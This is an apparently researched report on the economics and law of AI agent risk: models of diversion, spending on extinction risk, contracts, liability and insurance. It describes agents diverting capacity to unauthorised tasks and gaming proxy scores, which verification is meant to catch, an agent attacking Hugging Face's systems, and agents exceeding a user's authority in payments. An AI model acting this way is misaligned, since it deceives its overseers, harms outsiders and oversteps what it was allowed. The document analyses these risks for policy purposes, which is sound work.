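Diversion in the model also endangers other companies. With total diversion X, the probability of a common disaster is:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

ξ (xi) measures how dangerous diversion is. A disaster destroys part of everyone's income but leaves the agents' proxy scores alone. As diversion grows, companies expect to keep less of their profit, so useful work becomes less rewarding compared with the unauthorised task, and agents divert still more. If a disaster reduced the proxy score by the same proportion as profit, this feedback would vanish.

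When the feedback is strong, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. Pinter gives an example with three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The middle one is unstable, so the economy would tend towards one of the others, much as the two companies in the airline model end up with either full protection or none. But the example is extreme, because a disaster destroys 99% of income and has a probability of about 14% even in the best outcome.

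### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Companies in the model also decide how much capacity to install. Each takes wages and the risk of disaster as given, because its own effect on them is tiny. But when all of them expand, wages rise, which weakens price discipline. The risk of disaster also rises, which makes useful work less rewarding to agents and leaves people more likely to suffer the disaster itself. No company takes these effects into account when it decides how much to install.

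With a single industry and moderate feedback, companies therefore install too much capacity. In Pinter's numerical example, they choose 1, while the best level for society is about 0.86. This is the outsider problem again, except that every company both causes the loss and suffers from it.

A second industry can reverse the result. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers want both together. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. Software prices rise, which makes useful work more rewarding for agents at software companies. In one example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. Adding AI capacity in devices then slightly reduces total diversion, so device makers install too little AI.

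A tax on AI capacity could therefore do harm if it fell on the wrong industry. In the example, a small tax on software companies' capacity raises welfare, a tax on device makers' capacity lowers it, and an equal tax on both raises it. The case for expanding devices disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other. A government would need to know far more about agents' behaviour than anyone does now to set different rates for different industries.

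### Moving money from capacity to verification

In an extension of the model, owners can buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. More verification lowers ψ, the weight on the proxy score, and costs progressively more. At a given capacity, verification reduces diversion. Pinter finds that companies don't necessarily buy too little of it.

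An owner deciding how much verification to buy assumes that wages will stay the same. But when every owner buys more, agents do more useful work, companies compete for employees, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so agents return to some of their diversion, and each owner gets less from verification than expected. If diversion posed no common risk, owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification, and a small cut by all of them would raise welfare. With a common risk, extra verification also makes disasters less likely, so owners may buy too much or too little, depending on which effect is larger.

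The result is clearer if companies pay for the extra verification by installing less capacity. In a numerical example, they start with a capacity of about 1.196, of which agents divert 0.443, or 37%. Verification has already cut the weight on the proxy score by more than half. Suppose all companies raise verification by 0.01 and cut capacity by about 0.0054, which keeps their total spending the same. Diversion falls by about 0.0055, so nearly all the capacity they give up was being misused by agents. Useful output hardly changes, there is little reason for wages to rise much, and the risk of disaster falls.

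The shift is a small change that all companies make together, and it raises welfare only if diversion poses a common risk and the feedback is moderate. A government subsidy for verification might not produce it, because companies could also respond by installing more capacity. For the refund shop, the equivalent would be to run somewhat fewer agents and check them better. But the shop would get only part of the benefit, so it would have little reason to go first.

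Pinter had no data on how much capacity agents divert, so he asked four AI models for plausible values. Their twelve central assessments imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and that the yearly probability of a common disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The shared-risk feedback adds almost nothing to diversion. These figures are guesses by AI models about how AI agents behave, and the low diversion mostly reflects what he asked the models to supply. The same models also described 36 scenarios, two of which imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. The theory is useful for seeing the direction in which a policy might change behavior, but a government can't use these numbers to decide how strong the policy should be.

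### How much a whole society might spend

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what the United States should spend against the most extreme external loss, human extinction. The main case assumes:

- a 1% chance that AI causes extinction, realised once, ten years from now, if nobody spends anything to prevent it;
- half of that risk can be removed by spending;
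- spending equal to one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- an average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, a figure close to what US agencies use;
- future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, optimal spending falls to 8.3%. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year, in about 65% of them and zero in a third.

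The zero budgets have the same cause as in the Gordon and Loeb model, and Jones gives an approximate test for when they occur. Under the main assumptions, the removable risk is worth about 0.6 years of GDP. Multiplying that by ten years and by one half, the effectiveness of a year's GDP, gives 3. A result above 1 justifies some spending. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and the best budget would be zero.

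So the estimate depends heavily on the size of the risk and how well money reduces it, and nobody knows either number. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, stresses this uncertainty but says economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. The assumption about effectiveness seems weaker than the one about risk. Researchers have surveyed experts about the risk, but nobody knows what a safety programme costing a year's GDP would achieve, or whether there are enough qualified people to run even one a hundredth of that size.

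The calculation is more persuasive as evidence of a gap between private and social incentives. A 1% chance of losing 340 million American lives, valued at $10 million each, is an expected loss of $34 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that counted only its own destruction would put its expected loss from the same risk at $10 billion. Its executives presumably value their own lives and their families', but that adds little to the company's figure. The ratio between the two losses would be the same even if the risk were much smaller than 1%.

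Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs could fund safety research. This loosely resembles Pinter's shift from capacity to verification, since it would make capacity more expensive and spend the proceeds on safety. However, safety research is different from checking the agents that companies already run.

### Whether reputation and customers are enough

One counterargument is that companies already pay for the harm they do to others, because customers and investors punish them for it. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this. OpenAI investigated, paused training and expanded its monitoring without a court order. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the initial price, so it probably had a financial reason to respond well to the harm done to Hugging Face.

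Damage to a company's reputation adds to its own loss from a failure. In the example at the start of this section, suppose customers who hear about the failure take away business worth another $1 million. The company's best budget rises from about $34,700 to about $53,200. For that budget to reach $90,000, the company would have to lose $4 million in business, the same as the outsiders' loss. If only half of all failures were traced to the company, it would have to lose $8 million in business for each traced failure.

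Attacks by AI agents are hard to trace. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI said so. A smaller victim might not have noticed the attack, and a less forthcoming developer might have kept quiet. Forlini reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar incidents. A developer with poor logs would have had nothing to announce, so fear of bad publicity can discourage developers from monitoring their systems.

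Customers must also care about harm to strangers and have a safer developer to switch to. A business that uses a coding agent has good reason to leave if the agent deletes its files, but less reason if the agent breaks into another company's systems during a test. Even if the business wants to leave, the other leading developers may have had similar incidents. Reputation therefore protects customers better than outsiders, and it protects least against slow or scattered harms that nobody connects to a particular company. For a catastrophe on the scale that Jones considers, it could work only beforehand, because afterwards there might be no customers left to switch.

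## How prices, contracts and liability law divide the bill

When reputation gives a company too little reason to protect outsiders, a court can give it another by making it pay for the harm it causes. But the company may then recover the money through higher prices, or pass the loss to somebody else under a contract.

### How much of the cost customers pay

Economists use the same rule for the cost of a control as for a sales tax. In a competitive market:

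buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Elasticity measures how strongly buyers or sellers respond to a change in price. If a 1% price rise makes customers buy 2% less, the elasticity of demand is 2, ignoring the minus sign. The side that responds less pays more of an added cost, because it is less able to turn down the deal.

Suppose an AI service costs $10 per thousand requests, and every seller has to add a monitor that costs $1 per thousand requests. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, the price rises to $10.75, so customers pay 75 cents of the extra dollar and sellers pay 25 cents. If the two elasticities are reversed, perhaps because customers could easily go back to doing the work by hand, the price rises only to $10.25.

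In this model, each side bears the same share of the cost whether the law requires sellers or customers to buy the monitor. If customers had to buy it themselves for $1, they would want less of the AI service, and in the first case its price would fall to $9.75, so they would still pay $10.75 in total.

Customers may also want the monitor. If they would pay 40 cents extra for a monitored service, only the other 60 cents of its $1 cost is a burden to share. The price then rises to $10.85, which leaves customers 45 cents worse off and sellers 15 cents. If customers valued the monitor at more than $1, both sides would gain from adding it, and nobody would need to require it.

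The refund shop is in the middle of a chain, so it receives costs from the developer and passes some on to its customers. If the developer passes on 75 cents of a dollar in costs and the shop passes on 60% of that, the customers pay 45 cents, the shop pays 30 and the developer pays 25.

The rule is only approximate for AI models, because a few developers dominate the market. A monopolist with a constant cost per unit and a straight demand curve would pass on half of a one-dollar increase in that cost, whatever its starting price. A seller usually recovers less of a monitor's cost when it alone adds one than when all sellers must, because its customers can switch. Fixed costs, such as attack testing, don't change the price that earns a seller the most profit, so the seller absorbs them at first. Customers pay later if the expense drives some sellers out of the market.

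### Controls inside the price and controls sold separately

A developer can include a control in the price of its model or let each deployer decide whether to buy it. Suppose 100 deployers use the same amount of AI, and a control costs $1 per thousand actions. Forty of them value it at $1.50 and the other 60 at 50 cents. If the developer sells it separately at cost, 40 will buy it. If the developer bundles it with the model, all 100 will have it, including the 60 who value it at less than it costs.

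Bundling can be worthwhile when the control protects outsiders, even if the benefits to deployers alone don't justify the cost. If the control also prevents 70 cents of losses to outsiders per thousand actions, covering the other 60 deployers costs $60 and produces $72 of benefits. The case for bundling is weaker if the higher price leads those 60 to switch to a cheaper model without the control.

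Bundling suits controls that cost little to run and work the same way for everyone, such as Anthropic's weapons classifiers. It also suits controls that some customers would refuse. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate certain models as "Covered Models" and keep and review customers' inputs and outputs, even if it has agreed not to retain a customer's data. Customers with such agreements therefore bear part of the burden of the control through lost privacy, and can avoid it only by choosing another model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, likewise reserves the right to run automated abuse detection on Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers.

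Other controls depend too much on the deployer's business for a developer to bundle with the model. A developer can't tell which refunds a shop's manager should approve, and supplying every customer with a reviewer would be expensive. Amazon charges by usage for Guardrails, its configurable filters for Bedrock. Deployers can pay only for the filters they need, but those that care least about safety are likely to buy the fewest.

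A developer can also let customers switch off a control but give them a reason to leave it on. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) protect business customers against certain copyright claims, unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. AWS puts a similar condition on its protection. A customer that switches off a filter to avoid false alarms therefore takes on a legal risk that the seller would otherwise carry.

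### What the standard contracts cover

These protections are called indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. The main sellers' indemnities deal with intellectual property. If a publisher sues the refund shop because the agent's replies copied a book, the developer will usually defend the case and pay. But the indemnity doesn't apply if the agent sends money to the wrong person, even if the shop carefully followed the developer's safety instructions.

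For most other losses, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit what the company owes to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost data. The limit covers negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement has a similar 12-month limit, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Both contracts' limits also protect the customer, but the customer is more likely to suffer a large loss.

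Suppose the shop pays a developer $60,000 a year, and a fault in the model makes the agent issue $400,000 in false refunds. If the contract limits liability to 12 months of fees, the shop can recover at most $60,000 and bears at least $340,000 of the loss. It might recover nothing, because Anthropic provides its service "as is", with no promise that the model's answers are accurate, and an arbitrator might class the refunds as an indirect loss.

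The limit also reduces the developer's incentive to prevent the fault. If 1,000 similar shops had the same problem, they would lose $400 million and could recover at most $60 million. The developer would still have some incentive to fix the fault because unhappy customers may leave, but contractual liability would provide at most 15% of the incentive that full liability would.

Sellers accept even less responsibility for services they are still testing. Anthropic limits its liability for these services to $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is lower. Google Cloud caps its liability at $25,000, with exceptions such as injuries caused by negligence, and OpenAI accepts no liability. A deployer that adopts a new agent feature early therefore bears most of the risk when people know least about how it fails.

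The contracts also assign most of the checking to the deployer. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for deciding where human review is appropriate. OpenAI makes users of its agentic features responsible for the agent's actions, and requires them to set limits, give clear instructions, and review what the agent does. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms than these standard ones, but a small company probably has to accept them or choose another seller with similar terms.

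Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes over these contracts to arbitration, which is usually private, so other companies may learn very little from them. For example, a deployer may never hear that another deployer won compensation for a faulty model.

A contract between the shop and its developer cannot limit the rights of the customer's uncle, who never signed it. If he sues the developer, however, the contract may determine who eventually pays. OpenAI's agreement requires a customer such as the shop to cover outsiders' claims related to its own application. Anthropic's requirement is narrower, covering claims related to the customer's inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. If the uncle won damages from OpenAI over the shop's agent, OpenAI could ask the shop to pay them, but it could recover only what the shop can afford.

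### Who loses when an agent makes a bad payment

Suppose a user gives a shopping agent a credit card and asks for a $40 printer cartridge, but the agent buys a $900 printer. Under OpenAI's terms, the user is responsible for the transaction and must monitor the account and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

The bank may not refund the money. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The limit may not apply here, because the cardholder gave the agent the card and the seller had no reason to doubt the order. For debit cards and bank transfers, federal rules generally don't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the payer access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop that payer's transactions. Lawmakers wrote both rules with people in mind,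 so it isn't clear how courts will apply them to software.

If the bank treats the purchase as unauthorised, it can often take the money back from the seller of the printer. The seller might then pay for better checks on orders placed by agents, although it neither built nor used the agent that made the mistake.

A business has less protection than a consumer. When the refund shop's own agent pays the wrong person, the shop's bank has usually followed instructions from the shop's system, so the shop bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the recipient. AWS's AgentCore Payments, which was in preview in May 2026, connects agents to digital wallets. The customer is solely responsible for payments and disputes, and has to add appropriate safeguards, such as human approval. AWS can limit the size and number of payments, but has no duty to do so. If an intruder takes over the customer's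 account, the customer is still responsible for what happens in it, unless AWS caused the problem by breaching the contract.

The uncle's right to a refund depends on where he lives, because a thief tricked him into sending the money himself. In the United States he would often have no such right. Since October 2024, British banks have usually had to reimburse people deceived in this way, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Both banks therefore have a reason to buy better fraud monitoring, even though neither runs the shop's agent.

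### Paying for every loss, or only for carelessness

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes decide what is reasonable using Judge Learned Hand's rule that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

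The shop's second check on account changes costs $100,000 a year. It saves the shop $70,000 and saves outsiders $90,000. Suppose outsiders lose $120,000 a year without the check and $30,000 with it. If injured outsiders always sue and win what the law allows, the shop's yearly costs are:

| Rule | Without the check | With the check | Outsiders' uncompensated loss after the shop decides |
|---|---|---|---|
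| No liability | $70,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Negligence | $190,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability | $190,000 | $130,000 | $0 |

The shop buys the check under either liability rule. The check passes the Hand test because it costs $100,000 and prevents $160,000 of harm, so a shop without it would be negligent. A court might award only the $90,000 that the check would have prevented, but the shop would still be better off buying the check.

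Under negligence, outsiders bear the remaining $30,000 of harm, so the shop has no reason to count it when deciding how many tasks to give the agent. Under strict liability, the shop pays for that harm and may run the agent less. Because a company pays for every loss under strict liability, it also has a reason to get details right that a court can't easily judge. For example, a judge can see whether the company had a monitor but may struggle to decide whether its alarm threshold should have been slightly lower.

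Both rules become weaker when victims can't prove who harmed them. If only a quarter of the outsiders' losses led to compensation, the check would save the shop $92,500 under strict liability, which is less than the check costs. Good records help victims prove their claims, so a company worried about lawsuits may be tempted to keep fewer records. Audits can also become evidence in court.

### Companies that can't pay

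Liability gives a company little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company with $10 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year.

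A monitor that halves the risk would prevent an expected $5 million of harm a year, but under strict liability it would save the company only $50,000, because the company can't pay more in damages than its assets are worth. If the monitor costs $60,000, the company won't buy it. The monitor would be worth buying only if the company had more than $12 million in assets.

Shavell found that a negligence rule can work better for such companies. If the law treats the monitor as reasonable care, a company that buys it avoids liability. The company therefore buys the monitor, because the $60,000 price is less than the $100,000 it would otherwise expect to lose. The same is true for any company with more than $6 million in assets. But if the agent causes the disaster anyway, the victims get nothing from a company that bought the monitor, while under strict liability they would at least get its $10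 million.

Large deployers can also be unable to cover the losses they cause. Anthropic has enough cash to cover a $1 billion loss, but not the extreme catastrophes that Charles Jones considers. A large company could also run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets, since courts usually treat the two as separate. Governments could require companies to hold enough assets or insurance before they deploy a dangerous system.

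### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that an official correction moved the date from December 9, which is still the deadline for member states to change their own laws. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and five had made no known progress.

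According to Inside Privacy, the directive covers AI and other software, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products regardless of fault. This is narrower than the strict liability in the table because the injured person has to show that the product was defective. Defective roughly means less safe than people were entitled to expect, so a refund agent that makes a harmful mistake isn't automatically defective.

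The EU Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to prove their case. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that the company can then try to rebut the presumption. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court will presume that the product was defective, so companies have less reason to discard logs and test results to avoid claims.

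A manufacturer can't use a contract to reduce what it owes an injured person under the directive. The 12-month fee limit in its contract still matters when the deployer and the developer dispute how much each should pay. Reed Smith advises companies to review how their supply contracts handle compensation, software updates and access to the information needed to defend a claim.

The directive would do little to help the uncle. It lets individuals claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses. He might have a claim for the cost of recovering family photographs that a faulty agent deleted, but he would have to rely on other laws if the agent helped a thief trick him out of his savings. Businesses can't claim under the directive, so it gives the refund shop no new way to recover the cost of false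 refunds.

Some rules will still vary between countries. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence could matter greatly for agents, which often fail in ways nobody predicted. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping the defence for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it. A developer could therefore be liable for the same defect in Finland but not in Germany.

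The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring negligence claims over AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses therefore still depend on national negligence and contract laws, which differ across the EU's 27 members.

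### Court cases in Canada and the United States

In the best-known early case, a simple Air Canada chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline then refused to give him one. It argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statement, but in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Avoiding one payment of that size wouldn't justify spending much on monitoring. But a chatbot can repeat a mistake to thousands of customers, and the total expected liability might justify spending much more.

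American courts have begun to consider whether companies that supply AI, as well as those that use it, can be held liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that Workday's screening software discriminated against people who applied to its business customers. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning on their behalf. The ruling showed that a supplier may have to defend itself even when its customers make the final hiring decisions, though it didn't find Workday liable.

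In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that she could pursue product liability claims over the app's design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial decided whether the design was defective or what precautions the developer should have taken.

Agents that act on other companies' websites may need permission from those companies as well as from the user. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. If the user's permission isn't enough, developers may have to pay for identification systems or negotiate access with each website.

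A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

### Should developers or deployers be liable?

Kolt warns against basing liability on how much control a company had over an AI agent, as agency law often does with human agents, because a company could then escape liability by failing to control its agents. He suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. To judge who could have prevented it, he would look at each company's access to information, such as safety test results, and its power to change the agent.

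Those criteria often favour making developers liable. A developer can reduce a weakness for all its customers at once, while a deployer of a closed model can change little beyond the model's instructions and connected tools. The largest developers can also pay claims that would bankrupt most deployers.

But the developer doesn't know the refund shop's policies and didn't choose which accounts the agent could change. The shop could limit refunds to $100 with a few hours of engineering work. If the developer had to pay for every bad refund, the shop would have less reason to set the limit. The developer would probably charge all its customers more to cover the careless ones, and might also forbid useful but risky applications.

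Agency law offers a way to hold deployers responsible for supervising AI agents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt thinks a comparable rule could cover companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. But he doubts that the usual limit to foreseeable harm suits such unpredictable systems. If courts kept that limit, a company could avoid paying for a failure that neither it nor the developer had foreseen, and the victim would bear the loss.

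Holding specialised agents, such as those built for medicine or banking, to a higher standard than general ones could backfire, even though it seems reasonable. Kolt points out that the richest developers might then leave specialised agents to smaller companies, whose agents might be less safe. Those companies would also be less able to pay for any harm their agents cause.

When the developer and deployer are both solvent, it may matter little which of them the law initially holds responsible, because they can adjust their prices and contracts, as in Tsoy's model. It matters much more when one of them can't pay, or when a small deployer has to accept the developer's standard terms.

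Outsiders are best protected when they can claim the full amount from either company if both are responsible. The EU directive allows this when several businesses are liable for the same damage. Suppose a defective agent causes $5 million of covered injuries, and a court finds the shop 80% responsible and the developer 20%, but the shop has only $1 million. Under separate liability, where each company owes only its own share, the victims would receive at most $2 million. Joint liability would give them the full $5 million, with the developer paying at least $4 million.

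The developer would then have a reason to check how its customers use the model, or to refuse customers that couldn't pay for the harm they cause. That could protect outsiders, but it could also shut out small businesses whose agents are safe. And a developer responsible for only 20% of the harm could end up paying 80% of the damages.

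## Insurers as buyers of safety controls

When a company insures itself against large claims, the insurer pays for some of the company's failures, so it has its own reason to want the company's AI agents well controlled. Insurers seldom buy monitors for their customers, but they can charge lower premiums to customers who have them.

### How a premium can pay for a control

An insurer estimates what it will pay out on a customer in an average year, then adds a margin for expenses and profit. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, set out a formula for AI agents, which in simplified form is:

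premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The adjustments reflect the agent's safeguards, the customer's industry, and the risk that many customers will claim at once.

In this invented example, a deployer's agent has a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs $1 million in compensation and repairs, plus $200,000 in lost business that no policy covers. The deployer pays the first $100,000 of any claim, called the deductible. The insurer's expected payout is 2% of $900,000, or $18,000 a year. If the insurer's margin is 25% of the premium and it makes no adjustments, the premium is $24,000.

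A control that costs $10,000 a year would halve the chance of failure. The deployer will buy it if:

premium saving + own avoided loss > cost of the control

| Situation | Premium saving | Deployer's own avoided loss | Value of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer knows about the control | $12,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Insurer doesn't know | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Deployer has no insurance | none | $12,000 | $12,000 |

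An insured deployer buys the control only if the insurer can see it, even though the deployer would have bought it without insurance. Insurance can therefore reduce spending on safety as well as increase it.

The table assumes the insurer halves the premium when the risk halves. Actual discounts are usually smaller. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for good security in cyber insurance, and premium differences of up to about 40% for nuclear plants. A 25% discount would make the control worth $9,000 to the deployer, slightly less than it costs, and a 40% discount would make it worth $12,600.

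An insurer also has no reason to prevent harm for which its policyholder isn't liable. If the law gives the uncle of the refund shop's customer no claim against the shop, the insurer owes him nothing and won't offer the shop a discount for protecting him.

Insurance could do more about companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. An insurer that covered the full $1 billion of harm in the earlier example would gladly lower the premium if the company installed the $60,000 monitor. But the company can't lose more than its $10 million in assets, so it has no reason to buy a policy that costs millions a year unless a law or an important customer requires it.

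### What insurers can't see or don't yet know

An insurer can confirm fairly easily that a shop has set a $100 refund limit, but will find it much harder to tell whether the shop's reviewers read what they approve. Insurers have traditionally relied on yearly questionnaires, which Trout and colleagues say customers often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose.

If insurers can't tell careful customers from careless ones, the careful ones may leave, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose half of all deployers each cause $10,000 of claims a year and the other half each cause $30,000. An insurer that charges everyone the same must charge at least $20,000. Careful deployers may go uninsured rather than pay that much, and the insurer then has to charge the rest at least $30,000.

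Customers may also take less care once they have a policy, which economists call moral hazard. A shop could earn a discount in January for employing six reviewers and keep only three by June. Even an honest shop might change its agent's model or give it new tools during the year. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating technical tests every few months and auditing all the controls yearly. They hope that model developers and cloud companies will later send insurers data directly, such as whether a customer has switched off a content filter. That would be cheaper than an audit, but the insurer would also learn a great deal about the customer's business.

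Insurers have little loss history to work from. To estimate a 1% yearly risk to within about 20%, an insurer needs roughly 25 claims, which means observing 2,500 customers for a year. By then the agents will have changed. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months. Allianz's *AI Risk* adds that losses may lag behind adoption, so a first year with few losses would be weak evidence about the next.

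Tests can partly replace claims data. Trout and colleagues suggest running an agent on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails, and attacking it to estimate how bad a failure could be. They point to nuclear insurers, who estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years from very little data. A later study found that this was about right, while a government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000. But nuclear insurers had engineers inspecting the plants, and a reactor changes far more slowly than an agent.

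### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest test of whether premiums can make companies safer. The results are mixed, and most of the evidence is weak.

Many insurers hardly considered a customer's security when setting prices. In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), Romanosky and colleagues examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate, others based the price mainly on the customer's size and industry, and only some adjusted it for security practices.

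Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers have reduced harm, partly because ransomware insurance can encourage attacks by making victims better able to pay. The researchers are more optimistic. One reason is that some insurers do much better than others. They compare loss ratios, which are claims as a share of premiums, among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The gap between the best and worst quarters of these groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues think careful selection of customers, required controls and safety advice explain part of the gap.

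That comparison can't show how much the advice and controls helped, because the best quarter is defined as the insurers with the lowest loss ratios, and some of them may have been lucky. A surge in attacks would probably also widen the gap between lucky and unlucky insurers.

A survey of German businesses offers somewhat better evidence. Trout and colleagues report that cyber losses among insured businesses rose by around 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurance may have made those businesses safer, but insurers may also have accepted businesses that were already careful. A better study would compare similar companies before and after some of them bought insurance.

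Cyber insurers have helped spread at least one useful control, multi-factor authentication, which many now require. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have helped spread it much earlier, and limited the surge in ransomware, if competition for customers hadn't discouraged them from imposing requirements. An insurer that insists on a control may lose the customer to one that doesn't. Agreeing on minimum requirements would remove that problem, but competition law limits what insurers can agree among themselves.

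Insurers also don't always help companies learn from failures. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some have helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. An AI insurer might want detailed logs when it sets a premium, but not want them available as evidence if a victim sues.

Anaesthesia is a more encouraging case. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims data to find out what was killing patients. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the safety practices that came out of this work. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training presumably contributed too.

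For AI agents, these cases suggest that insurers will do best at spreading controls that are cheap and easy to check, such as spending limits. A premium discount is much less likely to make human reviewers review carefully.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most companies don't have a policy written for AI. They may still have *silent cover*, insurance that may pay for AI losses because the policy neither mentions nor excludes them. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* gives the example of a cyber policy that might cover a data breach involving an AI tool. An insurer that didn't consider AI when setting the premium won't have offered a discount for monitoring it, so silent cover can weaken a deployer's reason to buy controls, as in the middle row of the table.

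American insurers are now removing this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes the industry's standard wording, issued three forms that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can attach them to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, one form excludes all of these if they arise from generative AI. Another excludes only claims such as defamation, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. Similar exclusions will probably spread to policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors.

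Some insurers have sought broader exclusions. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but said it had no immediate plans to do so. By April, American regulators had approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms they had received, according to Trout and colleagues.

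An exclusion makes the deployer bear its own losses again. In the example, this raises the control's value to the deployer from $3,000 to $12,000, so the deployer should buy it. But the deployer has to know it has lost the cover. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says she thinks most don't. She also says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If so, an insurer that gives discounts only for ordinary cybersecurity will do little to make agents safer. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence about AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in persuading them that they need more of it.

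Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while American insurers still focus on exclusions. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, so a deployer may need a broker to find out what its policies cover.

### Policies written for AI

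A few insurers sell separate AI policies. Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it would cover up to $25 million per organisation, with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Its policy covers claims over an agent's wrong decisions, misuse of tools, and failure to hand a problem to a person. It also covers false or defamatory answers, leaked data, damage to other people's property, and some regulatory fines.

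Armilla looks for vulnerabilities in the AI model before it agrees to cover a company, and checks whether the company's risk management meets international standards, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. These refusals show which risks an insurer still doesn't want after studying AI systems closely, and they leave patients dependent on whatever the deployer can pay.

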